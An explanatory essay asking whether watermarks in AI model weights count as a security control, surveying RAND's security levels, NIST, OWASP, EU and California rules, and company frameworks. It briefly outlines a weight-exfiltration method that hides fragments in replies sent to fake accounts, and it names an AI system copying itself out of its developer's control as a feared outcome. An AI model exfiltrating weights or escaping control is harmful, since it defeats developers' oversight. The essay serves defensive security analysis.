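# Should watermarks in model weights count as a security control for frontier AI?

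## What weight marking is and what the dispute is about

Weight marking means hiding an identifying signal in an AI model's weights so that its developer can recognise a stolen or leaked copy and trace where it came from. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most marking schemes began as a way for companies to prove that a model was theirs. More recently, some people have suggested that a mark is also a defence against theft, and that security standards for the most capable models (usually called frontier models) should include one. Whether they should is far from obvious, because a mark doesn't stop anyone from taking the weights.

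### Why a stolen copy cannot come back

A large language model is stored as files containing billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why thieves would want them. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and methods that few people know. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip training and only has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and know its architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

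The owner also cannot undo the loss. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, so there is no object to seize and return. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close an account, but it cannot shut off a copy on somebody else's machines, and the holder of that copy can duplicate it again. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

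Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of an owner's systems. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which an intruder has already taken over a server that answers users' requests. The intruder opens fake customer accounts and hides fragments of the weights inside the ordinary-looking replies sent to them. This is slow, because the model in the paper's estimates has 1.8 trillion weights and fills 3.6 terabytes. An employee with a storage drive could be much quicker, and so could someone who breaks into an outside company that holds models for other people. In October 2026 intruders got into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. The breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks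 AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

An AI company's know-how about training is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that it generally can't be isolated as a single digital artifact. Model weights are such an artifact, which makes them easy to steal whole but also possible to mark.

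### Ten copies of one model

Suppose a developer makes ten copies of a finished model. It keeps three in its own data centres, sends five to cloud companies that will run the model for customers, and lends two to outside testers. Before each copy leaves, engineers use a secret key to change a few scattered weights by amounts too small to noticeably affect the model's behaviour. The changes encode the copy's number, from 1 to 10, which anyone with the key can read. Months later, somebody posts the model on a public site. The engineers download it, apply the key and read 7, and their records show that copy 7 went to one of the cloud companies.

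The number in the example is a watermark, a signal that the owner deliberately embeds in the weights or in behaviour that the weights produce. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) describes the usual requirements for a watermark in the weights, which is a string of bits that must barely affect performance, be hard for adversaries to find, and survive attempts to destroy it. The number is also a per-copy mark, because it differs from copy to copy. If the engineers had written the same number into all ten copies, they would have learned that the model on the site was theirs, but not where it had been.

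*FedTracker* (2022), a scheme for models that several organisations train jointly, shows one way to read a mark. Each participant *i* receives a copy whose weights *W* carry a string *F<sub>i</sub>* of plus and minus ones, and the owner keeps a secret matrix *A<sub>i</sub>* for each participant. To trace a leaked copy, the owner multiplies each *A<sub>i</sub>* by the copy's *W*, scores how closely the product resembles *F<sub>i</sub>*, and takes the participant with the highest score to be the leaker.

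Numbering ten copies takes only four bits, because four bits give sixteen combinations. But a mark that short risks false matches. If the developer applied the key to an unrelated model, it would get four more or less random bits, and ten of the sixteen possible results would point to one of the ten copies. The developer would then wrongly claim that the model was a copy of its own. With a random 128-bit number for each copy, the chance that an unrelated model exactly matches one of the ten drops to about 3 in 10<sup>38</sup>. Brown and colleagues also use 128 bits, but use them to record the time and origin of the copy, down to the data centre or server. They add redundant bits so that the mark can still be read after some damage, then spread the result over randomly chosen weights in one layer of the model.

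Recipients may also work together. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) illustrates this with a film distributor who sends advance copies to several reviewers, each with its own hidden code. The code identifies a reviewer who leaks their own copy, but several reviewers can splice together scenes from their copies to try to make a version that matches nobody's. Mathematicians have designed codes that still identify at least one culprit, provided the number of colluders stays below a fixed limit and they only mix material from their own copies.

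An owner who embedded no watermark may still be able to use an intrinsic fingerprint, a measurable property that weights already have from training and that models derived from them tend to keep. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) lists several places to look for one, including the weights, the model's internal activity as it processes text, and its answers to a fixed set of test questions. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* matched numerical patterns in the published weights of six Chinese models to a type of chip that the United States restricts from export to China. The patterns identify how the developers created the initial weights, which suggests but doesn't prove that they also trained the models on the same chips.

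An intrinsic fingerprint can establish which model leaked, but it cannot pick out copy 7, because all ten copies came from the same training run and share the same fingerprint. Xu and colleagues use "model fingerprinting" for both watermarks and intrinsic fingerprints. Other researchers use "fingerprint" for only one or the other, so "provenance marking" is a safer general name for using either to show where a copy came from.

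### Output watermarks and digital signatures

Many people take "AI watermark" to mean a hidden pattern in the text or images that a model produces, which serves a different purpose from weight marking. Such a pattern is meant to tell a reader whether a machine wrote a text, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) puts it in *Lasso*. It doesn't show whose computers the model was running on or how the model got there. A common method shifts the probabilities with which the model picks each next word. If the developer's own software makes this shift as the model runs, a thief who runs the stolen weights with other software leaves that step out. Some methods train the shift into the weights, but Xu and colleagues still class them as text watermarking because their aim is to trace text.

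Cryptographic signing is easier to mistake for weight marking because it also concerns the model file and its origin. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the procedure. The developer computes a hash of each file, a short digest that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. A customer who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. A match shows that the files are the ones the developer released, unaltered.

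The same sensitivity makes a signature useless for tracing a thief. Fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on new material, changes the hashes, so CoSAI has whoever modifies a model attach a new signature. A thief can also just leave the signature behind, because it is separate from the weights. CoSAI does list protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, but its example is of somebody who releases a model and falsely attributes it to a well-known producer, which is the reverse of the theft problem. Signing helps an honest recipient check a file, but a weight mark has to work on a copy whose holder doesn't want it checked.

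### Reading a mark, and what the reading tells

How an owner reads a mark depends on their access to the suspect model. In white-box checking, the owner has the weights and can inspect them directly, as in the example of the public site. In black-box checking, the owner can only send the model queries, say through a paid online service, so the mark has to show up in the model's behaviour, typically as an odd reply to a secret prompt. *EverTracer* (2025) needs an intermediate level of access. It checks for signs that the suspect model has memorised certain planted data, which requires the probabilities the model assigns to each word but not the weights.

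An owner can also use the two kinds of check in sequence. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, a 2024 paper on models that several data owners train together, proposes querying the suspect service until the answers incriminate at least one participant. That finding gives the owner grounds to demand the full weights, and inspecting them should expose any other participants involved. Neither kind of check can begin if a thief runs the model only in private.

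Even a perfect reading of the mark identifies only which copy leaked and, through the developer's records, which site or customer had it. This is source attribution. Thief attribution means finding the person, group or state that took the weights, and the mark cannot help with that. The reading would be 7 whether an employee of the cloud company uploaded copy 7, a criminal gang broke in and took it, or a foreign intelligence service broke in and passed the file on.

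Finding the thief takes ordinary investigation. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that after the first breach, Fireworks hired a cybersecurity firm, whose investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that hacks for money. A weight mark played no part in that account. The second breach came through a cloud provider. Fireworks knew which provider, but Claims Journal noted that the company gave no information about who was responsible. At best, a weight mark lets its owner identify the route of a theft but not the culprit.

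### What a security control is for

A security control is a safeguard an organisation uses to reduce the chance or harm of a security failure. A bicycle lock is plainly a security control, but it is less clear whether the serial number on the frame is one. Weight marking raises much the same problem, although a mark can't help recover stolen weights the way a serial number can help the police return a stolen bicycle.

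Specialists sort security controls by whether they prevent attacks, detect them, deter attackers, or help the organisation respond and recover. NIST (2024), the American standards institute, uses a similar list in its overview of its Cybersecurity Framework, which includes govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, but not deter.

A mark does not prevent theft. It can reveal a theft only after a copy has surfaced and someone has tested it, though that may be how the developer first learns of the theft. It fits best under response, which for NIST includes determining the root cause of an incident. Recovery, which NIST defines as restoring affected assets and operations, hardly applies, since the developer still has its model and cannot restore its secrecy. Whether a mark deters theft depends on the potential thief. A cloud company with a contract and a reputation has reason to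 fear a mark that identifies its copy, but if a foreign spy service stole that copy, the blame would fall on the cloud company.

Discussions of weight protection usually refer to RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system should be able to stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL5 the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable state agencies.

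### Three positions

The strictest position is that a standard for weight security should cover only the prevention and detection of exfiltration. Once a thief has a copy, a mark in the weights does not make the model any less useful to them. Requiring marks would also take up attention. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw an organisation away from its own security needs and towards a predefined list, and organisations would be tempted to tick off a mark because it is so much cheaper than guarding a data centre. RAND comes close to the strictest position by leaving planning for what happens after a theft out of its report's scope. But RAND calls such planning important, so leaving it to other work is not a judgement on marks.

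Others hold that attribution is a security goal of its own. Brown and colleagues argue that a mark lets an organisation spot stolen models in circulation, learn when and where the theft happened so that it can strengthen its safeguards, and go to court. The second reason matters most here. If a partner company's copy leaked, the weakness that let it out may remain, and the developer may be about to send that company its next model. The developer can fix the weakness without identifying the thief. The value of a mark depends on what the developer would have known without it. Good access logs might identify the source, but intruders can tamper with logs, and a partner company's logs may be poor. A mark has the advantage of being carried in the stolen copy itself. It adds little if the developer keeps only one copy in one place.

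The third position is that marking is useful, but for commercial purposes. Xu and colleagues treat the whole subject as copyright protection, and one of their two main cases is a company that takes an openly released model, changes it slightly and sells it in breach of the licence. This violates the owner's rights but leaks no secret. Brown and colleagues likewise describe earlier weight watermarks as proofs of ownership. Developers who want to win ownership disputes already have a reason to pay for marks, so a public standard could focus on measures that companies would otherwise neglect. But the other main case that Xu and colleagues give is a leak of private weights through a careless employee or a cyberattack, which they count as a security problem as well as a loss of property. Marks invented to protect copyright may also have other uses, but their original purpose affects which opponent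 the inventors had in mind. A company that quietly reuses a licensed model may put far less effort into removing a mark than a thief who expects a search.

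## What the security standards and company frameworks require

A developer could meet all of RAND's benchmarks, up to and including SL5, without marking its weights. The same is true of the newer drafts from NIST and from the SL5 Task Force, and of the main rules in California and the European Union. The nearest thing to a marking requirement is an optional control in NIST's general security catalogue, which doesn't mention AI models. Few of these documents explain their omissions, so interpreting the lack of a marking requirement takes some care.

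### How RAND built its levels

RAND (2024) based its security benchmarks on attackers' capabilities. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacking operations into five levels of capability. They then listed 38 ways of gaining access to the weights, such as cracking passwords, planting a device or bribing an employee, and asked experts how likely attackers at each level were to succeed with each one. The benchmarks include a defence against a particular attack starting at the lowest level where attackers have more than a 20% chance of success.

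For example, the experts gave amateurs and ordinary professional hackers at most a 20% chance of succeeding with bribes. They gave the next grade of attacker, which includes criminal syndicates and industrial spies, a 60 to 80% chance. The insider threat programme, which includes background checks and regular screening, therefore starts at SL3.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives a small selection of the measures.

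| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some protections for the weights | How a theft might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encryption; access only for relevant groups of employees | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops | Logs that nobody can edit; checks for stray copies on the company's network |
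| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disloyal employees, industrial spies | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard | Automatic alerts about unusual traffic; decoy weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated servers with hardware limits on outgoing data | Logs protected by hardware; closely watched decoys |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights | Constant supervision; frequent inspection of equipment |

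The limits on outgoing data are an example of a strong preventive measure. One of RAND's options at SL3 lets approved researchers run any code on the weights, but allows each only one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, a single researcher would need more than 80 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, and 50 researchers working together would need about 20 months. RAND advises setting the limits with a wide margin, because a thief might get good performance from a compressed or partial copy.

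RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so they don't strictly require anything. They matter because companies and later standards have borrowed their levels.

### What RAND includes instead of marks

RAND's detailed lists contain no watermark or fingerprint at any level, but they do include measures for tracking copies of the weights. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and the system records it. No more than 20 people may have the ability to make one. A developer that followed these measures would have the records it needs to interpret a per-copy mark. But the records cover only copies that the developer made on purpose, and nothing in RAND's lists would put an identifying number inside a stolen copy that appeared online.

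One possible explanation is scope, since RAND leaves planning for harm after a theft to other work. That excludes some uses of a mark, such as proving in court that a competitor is selling a stolen model, but it doesn't clearly exclude using one to find the leak. Even at SL1, RAND expects the security team to audit its logs after a breach, try to identify the flaw and close it. At SL2, the company must also report severe breaches to law enforcement. Brown and colleagues want marks for much the same purpose.

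RAND's method probably matters more. The researchers chose measures mostly by asking which of the 38 attacks each would block, and a watermark blocks none of them. They also considered general needs, such as several layers of defence, so the method didn't rule out a watermark, but it gave them little reason to propose one.

RAND may also have left out watermarks for lack of evidence. It excluded AI-specific defences that had little evidence behind them, such as pruning and distillation, two ways of making a smaller model, though it says these may turn out to be useful. It doesn't mention watermarks. RAND also wasn't very strict, because it included several AI defences that it calls less reliable than its other measures, such as a secret passage of text that the developer adds before each user's prompt.

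RAND includes measures that its own experts disputed. At SL3, it suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens the files. RAND says such decoys are controversial and many experts think they are ineffective, but it asks for better ones at SL4. Experts also had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data, which some called incredibly useful and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

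A developer plants both decoys and watermarks in advance to help expose a thief. But a decoy can alert the developer during the break-in, when there may still be time to stop it.

RAND also accepts deterrence as a reason to include a measure in its benchmarks, even if the measure doesn't physically stop a theft. At SL3, the company tells employees that it monitors their dealings with the weights, which RAND says is meant to deter disloyal ones. RAND suggests that the company might also announce that it will aggressively prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. At SL4, RAND recommends occasional integrity tests for employees. It admits that nobody knows how well these tests predict behaviour, but says that at least some kinds have deterred misconduct.

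A separate RAND guide to AI security lists 19 controls specifically for model weights and gives a reason for each. They include encryption, guards, network restrictions and regular software updates, but no watermark. The guide also matches each control to threats on published lists, and 16 of the 19 are labelled "Model Theft". That label comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks. OWASP's own entry on model theft recommended watermarking, which makes its absence from the RAND guide harder to explain.

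The guide's closest equivalents to a watermark are a central inventory of models in use and hashes and digital signatures, but these serve different purposes. The inventory helps a company govern and protect its own models, while hashes and signatures show whether somebody has altered the weights. The guide also includes measures that don't stop thieves. It lists regular backups as a defence against model theft, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen. A watermark could easily have qualified under such a loose standard.

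RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights does not cover watermarks because it is about protecting know-how, which has no single file to watermark.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft. It is meant to defend against an attack equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

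Their design keeps the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave sits inside a single facility and can run only tested and signed software. Physical limits on outgoing connections are meant to stop anyone from sending the weights out, even if every other defence fails. Moving large amounts of data between enclaves would therefore mean carrying an encrypted disk from one to the other.

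The design would also give each AI chip in an enclave a built-in cryptographic identity, which it would have to prove to other chips before they exchanged data. But none of the main measures gives each copy of the weights its own identity, so a disk that went missing between two enclaves would hold the same numbers as every other copy.

Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They say SL5 will need many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security standards. A mark doesn't take years to prepare, so this draft would probably omit marks even if the task force intended to require them later.

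Marks are also less pressing in the draft's main use case, a company whose AI systems carry out AI research internally. The models may be worth more in that role than as products for customers. Such a company would have fewer copies in outside hands, but it might still have several enclaves and want to know which one had leaked.

Thiergart and colleagues describe their goals as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical assets, which means keeping them secret, unaltered and usable. These are the three traditional goals of computer security. Tracing a stolen copy isn't one of them, but watermarks are still compatible with them, since finding a leak can help keep the next model secret.

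### NIST's control for tainted data

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes one, SI-20 (Tainting), that is close to what supporters of weight marking want. As reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-20 Tainting*, the control directs an organisation to "embed data or capabilities" in systems of its choice "to determine if organizational data has been exfiltrated or improperly removed from the organization". NIST added it in the catalogue's fifth revision, in 2020.

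NIST's simplest example is a set of false names and email addresses in an internal database. Nobody has a legitimate reason to write to these addresses, so if a message arrives at one of them, somebody has probably taken the database. *SI-20*, a summary by the security company UpGuard, adds two more approaches. One is software that contacts its owner after a thief has moved it. This would be difficult with weights, which are numbers and can't send messages by themselves. The other is a steganographic marker, a signal hidden inside ordinary data. A watermark in the weights is one example.

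NIST already treats a hidden signal in data as a security control, SI-20. But it only requires a way to tell whether data has left the organisation. It doesn't require a different mark in each copy, so a developer could satisfy it by putting the same mark in every copy of a model. The organisation also chooses which systems to cover, so it could mark its customer database but not its weights.

An organisation doesn't have to adopt every control in the catalogue. NIST publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for American government systems. Three are for security, covering systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and one is for privacy. UpGuard lists no baseline for SI-20 and rates the associated risk as low, so an agency that wants tainting apparently has to add it itself.

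A control can also come into use through an overlay, which adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. The SL5 Standard is a partial overlay that draws on ten of the catalogue's control families, including System and Information Integrity, which contains SI-20. Thiergart and colleagues take several controls from that family, on malicious code, secure start-up and signed software, but not SI-20. They plan to build later versions on existing government baselines, so SI-20 would be included automatically only if one of those baselines contained it.

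NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, and in January it published an outline of one with 59 candidate controls (NIST, 2026). Tainting isn't among them, but the outline is weak evidence about frontier models because it covers predictive AI. Its two examples are a system that forecasts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. NIST also says the list is incomplete, and it invited suggestions for further controls, including ones that aren't in the catalogue yet.

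Some of the 59 have names that sound like marking. "Provenance" is about tracing a system's components back to their suppliers, not tracing a stolen copy. "Accountability and Traceability" is about connecting actions within a system to whoever took them. "Prevent Exfiltration" is relevant to theft, but NIST's notes on it mostly cover attackers who extract information by using the model, and don't mention recognising a copy afterwards.

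NIST's planned overlay for developers, a later volume in the series, should matter more. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's current page, lists model weights among the components that the series will address. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In its January outline, NIST expected to finish the whole series in 2027. It could add marking to the overlay for developers by selecting an existing control, SI-20, and naming model weights as the thing to taint.

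### OWASP's changing advice

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models once recommended watermarking as one of the countermeasures in *LLM10*, the 2023–24 edition's entry on model theft. The one-sentence recommendation calls for a watermarking framework in the "embedding and detection stages" of a model's life. It doesn't specify whether the watermark should go in the weights or in the model's text output.

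A thief can steal a model by copying its file, or by sending the model many questions and training an imitation on its answers. OWASP's entry covers both, and several of its countermeasures, such as limiting how many requests a customer can make, are aimed at imitation. A watermark in the answers might carry over into an imitation and expose it. It would often help less with a copied file, because the thief can run the file with software that doesn't add the watermark.

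An early draft of an OWASP checklist, *V2. Model Lifecycle*, suggests considering watermarks for a model's responses when theft is a concern. The suggestion applies to only one of the checklist's three levels of strictness, and it covers watermarks in the model's outputs rather than its weights.

The 2025 OWASP top ten no longer has a separate entry for model theft. StrangelovaAI's *OWASP Top 10 2025 for LLMs* lists the tenth entry as "Unbounded Consumption", which covers excessive use of a model. That entry still recommends watermarking, but to detect unauthorised use of a model's outputs. OWASP has therefore moved away from marks in weights, if it ever meant to recommend them.

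### Public rules and company frameworks

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law lets each company choose its methods, so a developer could include watermarking, but a watermark alone would hardly count as protection against transfer.

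The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, companies state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The chapter also lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as encryption and alerts when somebody copies the weights to an unmanaged device. Watermarking isn't on the list, though a company may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims.

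The code also requires a secure register of every device and location where the weights are stored. This would be the most useful requirement in these documents to a developer that did mark its copies.

The companies' frameworks set broad goals and leave most of the engineering to their security teams. Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, which partly explains why it doesn't mention marks. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 aims to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. It calls for access controls, monitoring and attacker traps similar to RAND's decoys. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lists general safeguards such as layered defences, access management and audits. None of these versions makes weight marking a condition for training or releasing a model. The companies revise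 their frameworks often, and a company could mark its weights without mentioning it.

### The documents compared

"Absent" in this table means only that the document doesn't ask for a mark in the weights.

| Document | Date | Attacker in view | Weight marking | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, weight security report | 2024 | Five grades, from amateurs to top state agencies | Absent | Decoy weights; records of approved copies |
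| RAND, AI security guide | – | Thieves and saboteurs, not graded | Absent | Model inventory; hashes and signatures |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 Standard | March 2026 | Top-priority state operations | Absent from the main measures | Cryptographic identities for chips |
| NIST catalogue, control SI-20 | 2020 | Outside attackers and insiders | Optional, for data in general | Tainting |
| NIST, outline of AI overlay | January 2026 | Attackers of predictive AI systems | Absent from an incomplete list | "Prevent Exfiltration" |
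| OWASP, model theft entry | 2023–24 | People who copy or imitate a model | Watermarking recommended, location unclear | – |
| OWASP, "Unbounded Consumption" | 2025 | People who overuse or imitate a model | Absent | Output watermarks |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | At least insiders and non-state outsiders | Absent | Register of where weights are stored |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Internal or external parties | Left to the developer | Published account of security practices |
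| Google DeepMind's framework | September 2025 | Depends on the RAND level | Absent | RAND's measures |
| Anthropic's policy | May 2025 | Criminal groups and most insiders | Absent | Traps for attackers |
| OpenAI's framework | April 2025 | Not graded | Absent | Access management and audits |

### What an omission can show

A document may omit a control because it is out of scope, because the writers thought it too immature, or because they considered it and decided against it. Only the last reason would count directly against weight marking, and a document would have to state that reason for us to know it applied. None of these documents explains the omission, so opponents of marking can say that the standards don't require it, but not that it was considered and rejected.

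The omission of watermarks from the SL5 Standard is almost uninformative, because the draft covers only measures with long lead times. Their omission from NIST's outline is nearly as uninformative. RAND's 2024 report is somewhat better evidence, because its interviewers asked experts an open question about which measures should be a high priority and specifically invited ones unique to protecting model weights. If many of the 32 experts had thought watermarks essential, one might expect the report to mention them. But the experts knew that the subject was preventing theft, and the report doesn't list rejected suggestions.

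RAND's guide is the hardest one for supporters of watermarking to explain. It is specifically about weights, considers theft, and refers to an OWASP entry that recommended watermarking, so scope is a poor explanation for why it doesn't recommend watermarking too. But RAND may have taken only the names of threats from OWASP, or read the watermarking advice as being about outputs.

The documents that don't mention watermarks are also related, so their omissions are not independent evidence. Two come from RAND, and the SL5 Standard and Google DeepMind's framework both use RAND's levels. The SL5 Standard and NIST's outline both take their controls from the same catalogue. If RAND had included a watermark in SL3 in 2024, several of the later documents might well include one too.

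## Does attribution count as security?

Most official definitions of a security control are broad enough to include a per-copy mark, because knowing which copy leaked can help a developer protect its other copies and its next model. But that doesn't mean a security level should require a mark. Standards leave many recognised controls optional, and a developer with good access logs may learn very little from one.

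### The argument for leaving marks out

The case against counting marks as controls goes like this:

1. The theft of model weights is irreversible.
2. A security control must lower either the chance of theft or the harm that theft does.
3. A mark that someone reads after a theft does neither.
4. Therefore, a mark is not a security control.

This argument is a reconstruction, because the standards that leave out watermarks don't explain why. People who campaign for better weight security mostly write about prevention and don't discuss watermarks. For instance, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes an American government programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and counterintelligence. It neither includes measures for tracing stolen copies nor argues against them.

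The argument is intuitively appealing because of what people fear from a theft. In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg lists several outcomes to avoid: a terrorist using a stolen model to create a bioweapon, a hostile state using one for war and surveillance, and an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control. Learning which copy the terrorist had used would not undo the attack, and if the AI system had copied itself, there would be no human thief to punish.

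### How much of the loss is permanent

Premise 1 is well supported. In *Underlying Technical Models for Information Technology Security*, a NIST guide, Stoneburner (2001) writes, "Once lost, confidentiality cannot be restored," and concludes that detection and recovery, which help to keep data intact and available, do not apply to confidentiality. A hospital can restore deleted patient records from a backup, but it can't make records secret again after reporters have read them.

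But the developer has permanently lost the secrecy of only one model. It usually has other models on the same servers, and it will probably train a better one within months. If the thief got in through a badly configured server at a cloud company, the developer can still fix that server. RAND points out that securing specific copies of a model has no value once the model is publicly available. The same should be true once a thief has posted a model for anyone to download. From then on, reading the mark can improve security only by protecting something other than that model.

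Secrecy can also be partly lost. It is bad if one criminal group has a dangerous model, but worse if they all do. An intruder who has copied one model may still be inside the network and copying others. Stoneburner's own advice on managing risk includes limiting the extent of an attack, which would make little sense for secrets if every breach were total from the start.

### What counts as a control

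NIST's online glossary gives several definitions of *security control*. The one used in its main catalogue describes safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. A watermark doesn't protect the confidentiality of a model that has already leaked. But the definition covers all the information in the system, so a measure that helped keep the next model secret could qualify.

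Some of the glossary's other versions of the definition add that a control helps to meet a set of defined security requirements. This doesn't help decide what a standard should say, because the answer depends on what the standard already requires. Marks would fit the definition if the standard required developers to be able to trace leaked copies, but they might not otherwise.

The international definition is closer to premise 2. ISO/IEC 27002, a general catalogue of security controls from the international standards body ISO, defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). NIST's *security control and privacy control* includes similar definitions from some other NIST publications, one of which allows for legal controls. Stoneburner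 treats risk as the probability of a harmful event combined with its impact, so anything that reduced the probability or impact of weight theft would be a control.

ISO's catalogue includes several controls that an organisation uses only after something has gone wrong, including collecting evidence, learning from incidents and a disciplinary process for staff. These controls don't reverse the original incident, but they can reduce the risk of another by exposing a weakness or showing employees that there are consequences.

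These examples show that premise 2 is ambiguous. It could mean that a control must reduce the chance or harm of the particular theft it responds to. A mark would usually fail that test, but so would collecting evidence and learning from incidents, which ISO counts as controls. Premise 2 could also mean that reducing the risk of future thefts is enough. In that case premise 3 is no longer obvious, because a mark might do that. The argument looks conclusive only if "theft" means any theft in premise 2 and one particular theft in premise 3.

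A supporter of exclusion could reply that ISO's catalogue is for organisations of every kind, and that a standard for model weights should be narrower. That is a reasonable preference about the standard's scope, but it doesn't follow from what a control is. Such a standard would also exclude measures other than watermarks, such as investigating breaches and correcting their causes, which companies are expected to do under RAND's security levels.

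ISO also notes that a control may not always have its intended effect. So a mark that thieves sometimes remove could still be a control, just as a lock that burglars sometimes pick is still a lock. How often marks survive matters a great deal to whether they are worth requiring, but much less to whether they count as a control.

### Accountability as a security goal

Some official lists of security goals go beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability. Stoneburner adds accountability, the requirement that an action can be "traced uniquely" to whoever took it, and assurance, good reason to believe that the measures for the other four goals work. According to Stoneburner, accountability supports deterrence, finding faults, detecting and preventing intrusions, recovering afterwards and taking legal action.

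NIST withdrew Stoneburner's guide in August 2018, on the grounds that its model predated NIST's current risk management frameworks. The withdrawal notice contains no criticism of accountability, and NIST's glossary still has almost the same definition of it, taken from a later introduction to computer security and a 2015 glossary for American national security systems. Both sources define accountability as a "security goal".

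ISO has been more cautious. Its 2018 vocabulary, adopted by the Slovenian standards institute (SIST, 2020), defines information security as preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. A note adds that other properties, including accountability, "can also be involved". In July 2026 ISO replaced that vocabulary with *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), an overview that is "no longer a terminology document".

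NIST's main definition of a control doesn't mention accountability, as opponents of marks can point out, but the catalogue that uses this definition includes a family of controls called Audit and Accountability. Washington University in St. Louis' *Audit and Accountability* describes their purpose as keeping records that let an organisation investigate and report unlawful or unauthorised activity. NIST evidently thinks that records of who did what can help protect the three traditional security goals, even when someone consults them after the event.

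### Deterring a thief

A watermark could deter theft if potential thieves know about it and fear the consequences. *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), by the Microsoft computer scientist Butler Lampson, makes the general argument. It says people accept locks that any determined burglar can defeat because everyday security depends on "value, locks, and punishment". Locks keep out casual intruders by making a break-in more trouble, but most property is safe because the police catch enough burglars to make burglary unattractive.

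In Lampson's account, a criminal weighs the value of the loot against the cost of punishment times its probability. Suppose someone offers an employee at a cloud company $1 million for a copy of a model, and the employee would regard punishment as a $5 million loss. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected cost is $500,000 and the theft looks profitable. If a watermark raises the chance to 30%, the expected cost is $1.5 million and the employee should refuse.

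Lampson built this reasoning into a general account of computer security, which lists five defensive strategies: keeping everybody out, keeping out only the bad guys, letting them in but limiting what they can do, undoing the damage, and catching and prosecuting them. Lampson acknowledges that undoing the damage doesn't help with secrecy. Once weights are stolen, catching and prosecuting the thieves is therefore the only one of the five that can still work. RAND also accepts some weight security measures mainly for their deterrent effect.

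The main objection to relying on this argument also comes from Lampson, who notes that in national security the stakes are much higher and there are no police or courts to punish attackers, so avoiding mistakes matters more. A foreign intelligence service has little to fear from an American prosecutor. The sum above also overstates what an employee at a cloud company has to fear, because the mark identifies only the company's copy, and the company must still work out which of its staff took it. That may be feasible if five people had access, but if 500 did, the mark hardly changes the probability of punishment.

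A thief who knows about the marks may also be able to choose which copy to steal. A dishonest employee of the developer could take the copy intended for a cloud company, so that suspicion falls on that company. Another thief might keep the stolen model private instead of selling it. That would reduce harm by limiting the model's spread, but the developer might never learn of the theft, and private use by a government or a terrorist group is among the outcomes that people fear most.

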